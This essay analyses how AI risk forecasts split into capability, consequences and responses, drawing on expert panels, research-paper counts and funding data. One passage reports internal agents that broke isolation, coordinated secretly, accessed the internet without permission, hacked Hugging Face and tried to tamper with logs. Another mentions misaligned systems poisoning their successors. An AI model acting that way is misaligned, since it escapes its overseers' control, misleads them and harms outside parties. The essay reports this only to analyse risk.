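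Whether automated AI research could keep accelerating depends largely on a number that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call *r*. Once AI does all the research, *r* compares the growth of this automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady pace if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

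Other obstacles may well slow AI-driven research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody has measured which research tasks will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues also report that, on the limited data available, a runaway loop driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though it is unclear whether they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that better performance on general tasks may not speed up the research activities that hold development back.

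When companies use AI to speed up AI research, it is hard to tell what a disagreement about future capability is about. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI has doubled the pace of progress, but one expects the pace to stay doubled and the other expects it to double again each year. If a year's progress at the old pace is one step, the first expects six steps in three years and the second expects 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. A survey about capabilities in 2029 would show a large disagreement, although the two agree about today's AI and differ over what happens when companies use it for research.

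### What forecasters expect from the loop

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 of its expert panel, in November and December 2025, to collect forecasts about this mechanism.

| Subject | Part of the loop | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | Capability | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | Input | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024 |
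| Top AI companies' value per employee | Consequence | $20 million by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | Consequence | Close to today's 7% until 2040 |
| Three companies, each with at most five employees, worth $10 billion or more apiece | Consequence | Even odds by the end of 2032 |

These forecasts describe steady rather than explosive growth. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the coding measure, the level the median expert expected in 2030. But a reader of the institute's summary pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

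The summary doesn't cover the link itself, which is how much faster AI would improve if it reached a given level of skill at research. We can't infer what panellists believe about that from their other answers. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. Two people could therefore give the same forecast while holding opposite views about whether the loop works.

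In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) and the institute did ask about the link. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap came from disagreement about whether AI would have that ability.

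Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about how society would respond to such an acceleration. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they remained far apart. These results are only suggestive, since the study had 18 participants. Experts also tended to assume that such acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split, so part of the remaining disagreement may still be about capabilities.

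Forecasters can apply the split to a feedback loop by putting a date on each component, as the pilot shows. Capability in 2027 depends on how companies use AI in 2026, and capability in 2028 depends on how they use it in 2027. Forecasters can still assume a given ability at a given date and say what would follow.

### Responses that depend on capability

People may respond to AI because it has become more capable or because it has done visible harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the adversarial collaboration, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that AI risk received after GPT-4. They thought the risk had fallen after a more capable model arrived, which makes sense only if capability affects the response. Many respondents to the economic survey similarly expected rapid AI progress to make new policies more likely.

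Governments might act before AI causes a disaster. The expert panel gave even odds that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030, while the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2031 was at most one in four, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Panellists disagreed about what prompts a government to act. Some took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would follow. Others thought that companies' restraint would replace government action.

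People can also be alarmed about AI without acting on it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At the time, METR was in the middle of the study that found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as before.

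The earlier formula allows for this dependence by using the probability of a response *given* the capability. The error comes from using the overall probability of a response instead, which is what most policy questions are about. Ben's case shows how large the error can be. His 4.5% came from a 0.3 chance that the capability arrives, a 0.3 chance of harm if nobody responds, and a 0.5 chance that people adopt a response that removes all the harm.

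Suppose that even chance applies only if the capability arrives, and that otherwise he puts adoption at 10%. His overall probability of adoption is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. Someone who asks Ben for each number separately and multiplies them will get

0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.070

Ben's actual estimate is 4.5%, but treating the factors as independent gives 7.0%, which is more than 50% too high. If Ana comes to share his view of the response, her actual estimate will also be 4.5%, and the same mistake will raise it to 4.9%. Her error is smaller because she is nearly sure the capability will arrive. The two would then appear to disagree about the total even though their actual estimates are the same.

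Adoption can also vary with how strong the capability turns out to be. Ben's 30% could be split equally between a modest version of the capability, which has a 20% chance of causing the harm if nobody responds, and a strong version, which has a 40% chance. In each row below, the chance of adoption averages 50%.

| Adoption if modest | Adoption if strong | Chance of harm if modest | Chance of harm if strong | Ben's total |
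|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 8% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 32% | 5.4% |

If people respond more readily to stronger AI, as in the second row, assuming that capability and response are independent overstates the risk. In that case, the weaker AI is also the more dangerous one, because it can do harm without alarming people enough to act.

The third row is closer to what Chan and colleagues fear, which is that progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare responses in advance. The AI Security Institute likewise warns that faster progress could outrun the development and testing of safeguards. If the third row is more accurate, assuming independence would understate the risk. Which row is more accurate probably depends on how quickly AI moves from modest to strong, and forecasters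 could be surveyed on this by asking them about adoption separately at each level.

Some responses are also meant to change capabilities. If AI companies did what Amodei asked, later models would be less capable than they would otherwise be. Dating each claim helps here too, since a slowdown agreed in 2026 affects capabilities in 2027.

### Where do harmful goals belong?

Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to work on hacking evaluations in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

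Their skill at breaking in was a capability, and their isolation was a response that failed. Their inclination to break out is harder to classify. It could count as a property of the system, like its skills, since evaluators can test for both and anyone who uses the model gets both. It could also count as a consequence of ordinary training, the convention adopted earlier, or as another failed response, because developers might have been able to train it away.

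Automated research makes the choice even harder. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A new model's goals would then come partly from older models rather than from its developers' choices.

The choice can determine which component seems to matter most. Dan and Ella, two more invented forecasters, have totals about as far apart as those of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

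| Question, assuming "yes" to those above it | Dan | Ella | Ella's figure divided by Dan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to cause a catastrophe? | 45% | 90% | 2 |
| Will it have goals that could lead to one? | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Would those goals lead to one if nobody intervened? | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Will people fail to prevent it? | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.18% | 21.6% | 120 |

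Multiplying the ratios within each component shows how much of the 120-fold gap it accounts for.

| Goals question counted under | Capability | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Consequence | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Response | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Whichever component includes the goals question accounts for far more of the disagreement than the others. Dan and Ella could therefore each claim that the argument is mainly about a different component without changing any of their beliefs.

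The same thing can happen with real data. Two of the four drivers of disagreement in the collaboration fell mainly under consequences, and one of those was how often AI develops dangerous goals. Moving that driver to responses would leave two drivers under responses and one under consequences. Carlsmith's premise about how hard it is to avoid such goals covers much of the same ground, but it was placed mainly under responses.

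It is safer to give the goals question its own row and check whether a conclusion about the largest component holds however that question is classified. It is better still to split it into a question about consequences, how often ordinary training will produce such goals, and one about efficacy, how much a particular extra measure would reduce that. People who agree that ordinary training is dangerous may still disagree about whether anything better is available.

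### The UK government's five uncertainties

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, avoids this problem by giving safety its own category. Its five critical uncertainties are capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context. The office consulted more than 70 experts and wrote five scenarios, which it scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

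| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Capability means much the same here as in the three-way split, and use corresponds to adoption. There is no row or column for the UK government's response. GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy off", assuming no new UK policy, so that officials could test their own ideas in each one. GO-Science itself calls that assumption implausible.

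Ownership doesn't clearly belong to any of the three components. The first and fourth scenarios both score 5 for capability. In the first, anyone can obtain and adapt the most advanced systems, and serious harm comes from misuse and accidents. In the fourth, access is tightly limited, and GO-Science warns that a few companies controlling such systems would hold a huge amount of power. Testing the models couldn't distinguish the two scenarios. The right response also differs, because rules for the original developers would do little in the first scenario, where anyone can modify the systems.

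Ownership can be both a condition for AI progress and a result of it. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in Wave 9 of the panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Such a forecast fits under consequences, but the formula would still omit who controls the systems today.

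The GO-Science scenarios can't show how much ownership matters, because they differ in several ways at once and have no probabilities. Access scores only 1 or 5. GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, and global cooperation never scores above 3.

Forecasters could instead add ownership to the formula as another condition and estimate the chance of harm separately for widely available and tightly held systems. This would be most useful for harms that a few users could cause, such as an engineered epidemic. But each two-way condition doubles the number of forecasts. Two levels of capability, each with and without a response, require four forecasts of harm. Adding two kinds of ownership makes eight, and adding safe and unsafe systems makes sixteen. The economic survey took respondents about eight hours with only three scenarios.

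## Which of the three is most neglected?

A survey that already takes eight hours can't include sixteen versions of every question, so researchers have to leave most versions out. Calling part of the subject neglected may mean that few people ask about it, that it gets little work or money, or that the evidence is weak given how much depends on the answer. These don't always go together, since thousands of researchers can work on safeguards without anyone asking how much harm the safeguards prevent.

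### Which questions people ask

Forecasting surveys rarely cover responses. Of the 41 questions and subjects from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel counted earlier, 26 were about consequences (including adoption), 11 about capability and only one about a response. That one was about feasibility, as are most policy questions on public forecasting sites.

Numerical estimates of efficacy are harder to find, and even fewer studies estimate both a policy's efficacy and its chance of adoption. The biology experts estimated how much a package of safeguards would reduce the risk, but not whether governments would adopt it. Users of forecasting sites predict whether a law will pass, but not what it would do. Without both numbers, nobody can calculate how much harm will remain. The economic survey collected both for six policies, but only the adoption forecasts will ever be checked against what happens.

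### Where the research goes

Counting research papers gives a different result. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share mainly about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, just overtaking ethics, which was at 6.0% in 2025. The paper defines safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Its ethics category covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

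The table shows the subjects of the 2,182 safety papers. The last column is an addition to Silva and Oduro's data.

| Main subject | Papers | Share | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% | Hard to place |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses, and resisting attacks | 549 | 25.2% | Response |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | Response |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | Response |
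| Supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors | 113 | 5.2% | Response |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% | Response |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% | Capability |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% | Any |
| Everything else | 199 | 9.1% | Mixed |

More than half of these papers are about technical responses, so AI researchers do not neglect responses, but they seldom find out what happens when people use the systems. Silva and Oduro report that 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores, while 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% use audits. Similarly, a test score fell after Moonshot changed its training data, but nobody knows whether crime also fell.

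The count of 11 papers on dangerous capabilities doesn't show that capability measurement is neglected. An ordinary benchmark paper would count as general machine learning here, and METR and the AI companies often publish their own results. The figure of 21 also leaves out most policy research, because economists, lawyers and political scientists publish much of it outside these conferences.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched 9,439 papers on generative AI for research on AI in everyday use. The papers came from five leading companies and six US universities and were dated January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Four papers covered moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely to stop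 harmful output. The researchers looked for keywords in titles and abstracts, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine, so they will have missed some relevant papers. If they missed half, the shares for high-risk areas would still be only 8% and 12%.

### Where the money goes

Funding is growing fast but is hard to divide among the three. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A technical safety grant could pay for a test of dangerous capabilities or for a new safeguard, so these totals don't show which kind of work gets more.

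Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Manifund doesn't divide the giving among the three components, and its list omits governments' and AI companies' own spending.

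### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that society needs many defences against AI risks and that alignment is only one of them. They think the most neglected is resilience, which roughly means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and colleagues sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI company leaders take only AI's power seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics also take only AI's power seriously, and they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people recognize the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption. Kapoor and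 colleagues find that too few people take both seriously.

Their example is medicine. Someone in the first group expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone in the second replies that clinical trials take years, and the discussion often ends there. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether drug testing could be faster. This question is about a response, whereas the first person stopped at capability and the second at adoption.

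The funding figures only partly support their claim about resilience. Manifund reports that in June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Only two other funders on the list expect to give more than that on all their AI safety work this year. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million, is another large investment in resilience.

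However, the foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Its programme also includes the safety of AI models, which is closer to alignment than to resilience as Kapoor and colleagues use the word. The foundation has publicly named three people who work on the programme, while all the funders on the list have about 140 staff in total. Some of the other funders may support resilience under a different name.

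Much of what makes a society resilient is funded separately from AI work. Hospitals, cybersecurity and unemployment insurance would help people cope with harm from AI, and countries spend far more on these than anyone spends on alignment. So the claim is more convincing for resilience designed with AI in mind, and for institutions such as courts and legislatures, than for biological defence. Kapoor and colleagues also have a stake in the claim, because they made it while announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will work on resilience.

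### The case for consequences

Economists and biologists have quantified some of AI's possible effects, but researchers have done much less work on how it might change politics, institutions or the distribution of power. The expert panel's forecast about democracies becoming authoritarian is one of the few on the subject.

Even research on "social impact" may not cover effects of this kind. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impact, and their reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But the study covered only effects that someone can assess from the model and how its developer made it. It left out inequality,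 trust and the concentration of authority, which depend on how people use a model. That limit is sensible for a study of model reports, but it excludes many of the largest effects AI could have.

The conference papers have a similar gap. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, 65% are about fairness or privacy, and only 33 are mainly about environmental or societal impact. Some other counts of societal research use a looser test. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) used a program trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to detect ethical or societal concerns, including those a paper mentions only as motivation. A count like this can rise without anyone measuring an effect on society.

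Silva and Oduro's main complaint is about whose harm researchers study. Only 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that researchers who define safety as preventing catastrophe also decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The definition has practical effects, because most developers' safety frameworks, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, have no threshold for discrimination. A developer whose framework lacks one could find that its model puts Black job applicants at a disadvantage and not have to add any safeguard.

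Political effects are also hard to study because they have no obvious unit. Economists can forecast GDP and biologists can forecast deaths, but people disagree about how to measure a company's power over a government. Without a workable measure, it is difficult to forecast such effects or show that a response has reduced them.

### Have policy researchers already studied responses?

A labour economist could fairly object that responses are the best studied of the three. For decades, researchers have evaluated policies by comparing similar people who were and weren't covered by them, as in the wage insurance study. These comparisons are better evidence of whether a policy works than any forecast. A count of forecasting questions leaves this work out because evaluators rarely present their results as forecasts.

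This is a good answer for familiar policies aimed at familiar problems. It is less helpful for restrictions on releasing AI models, which have very few precedents. Even when past results exist, someone has to judge how well they apply to AI before a government can use them. For example, wage insurance shortened unemployment for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Surveys could ask for a forecast about the same response to AI, such as how many months of unemployment it would save people displaced in 2030, and respondents would have the measured effect from trade as a starting point.

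### What would an answer change?

The third kind of neglect depends on the decision someone has to make. Suppose a harm would cost $100 billion and has a 2% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $2 billion. A government can spend $400 million on a safeguard that is equally likely to remove 5% or 50% of the risk. On average it removes 27.5%, which is worth $550 million, so the government should buy it, for an expected net gain of $150 million.

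Suppose a trial could first reveal whether the safeguard is effective. The government would then buy it only if it were, gaining $600 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $300 million on average. The trial is therefore worth up to $150 million.

Better forecasts of the risk might be worth nothing. If they showed the chance of harm to be 1.5% or 2.5%, the safeguard's expected value would be about $413 million or $688 million, respectively. Both exceed its cost, so the government would buy it either way.

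With different numbers, capability matters more. Suppose the harm requires a capability that has an even chance of never arriving. If the capability arrives, the harm has a 4% chance of happening, so the overall risk is still 2%. If the government learned that the capability would never arrive, it could save its money. If it learned the opposite, it would buy the safeguard and expect to gain $700 million. Its average gain would be $350 million, so learning whether the capability will arrive is worth $200 million, more than the trial.

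None of the three is always the most valuable to study. But capability questions tend to get answered over time, because developers keep releasing models and other people keep testing them. Nobody finds out how well a safeguard works just by waiting. That is a good reason to spend additional research money on efficacy, except when a response takes so long to prepare that the government can't wait to see what AI can do.

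### Why the imbalance persists

Evaluators can run many capability tests soon after a model is released, and a company with a good score has a strong incentive to publish it. The laboratory trial with novices, by contrast, took eight weeks of lab work and cost $1.9 million, though it examined only one step on the way to an epidemic. Researchers measuring a policy's effect usually have to find similar people or places without the policy, then wait for the outcome. When a law covers a whole country at once, there may be no comparison group.

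Companies also have little reason to fill the gap. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers said they give social-impact disclosures low priority unless these help sell the product or satisfy a rule. Strauss and colleagues point out that the best evidence is in AI companies' records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. Those records could also expose bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and lead to lawsuits.

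Strauss and colleagues suggest giving outsiders different levels of access. Approved academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they need. Legal protection, like that given to banks when they report suspicious transactions, would encourage companies to take part. This access would make consequences easier to study. If the records show when a company changed a safeguard, researchers could also study responses by comparing what happened before and after the change.

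Even STABL's research agenda begins with a capability question: how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. This is a reasonable place to start, because the speed of that progress affects how much time institutions have to adapt. In STABL's early tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. A new organisation can get a result like this long before it can show that a reform has made any institution more resilient.

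### Could AI forecasters supply the missing numbers?

AI could at least make it cheaper to ask more questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes trying a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. Such systems usually consist of a general-purpose AI model and software that guides it through a long research process. He asked for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

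At that price, forecasting every combination of four yes-or-no conditions would take sixteen forecasts and cost $128. Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 safety measures across four areas of risk. Forecasting the risk in each area with no measure, and then with each measure separately, would take 112 forecasts and cost about $900.

These systems now do well on forecasting questions whose answers can later be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, as of July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The benchmark includes dataset questions, generated automatically from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records, and market questions, taken from forecasting sites. Cassi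 AI also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment had found superforecasters almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on those questions.

The institute is cautious about this result because the human scores date from 2024, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. Parity is also consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

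For questions about responses, the gaps in ForecastBench matter more than who is ahead on it. Good Judgment points out that it doesn't test the ability to write good questions. Writing them is a large part of the difficulty with policy, as the expert panel found when a government suspended access to two AI models and the suspension didn't count as restricting a release. ForecastBench also doesn't test whether a system can estimate what difference a policy would make, because the institute can score only what happened.

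Alexander thinks AI may have an advantage here because a system with no money at stake can follow an instruction to estimate a policy's causal effect, whereas people betting on the policy's outcome have to allow for what its adoption reveals about the circumstances. FutureSearch added a feature for such estimates after seeing a draft of his post, but an AI system can follow the instruction and still give an inaccurate estimate.

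He also asked both systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with verification of what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and energy into such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad. He may be right, since AI experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters before. The two systems' close agreement is not much evidence either way, because they may rely on similar underlying models and sources. But AI forecasts won't change many policies if people trust them only when they like the answer.

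AI forecasters could earn more trust by predicting the results of trials and policy evaluations before publication, as Parry and colleagues had people do for the laboratory trial. A randomised trial has a comparison group, so it can measure an effect, and ForecastBench can't score predictions of effects. A system that did well on dozens of unpublished trials would have a track record of predicting effects, though mostly ones small and quick enough to test.
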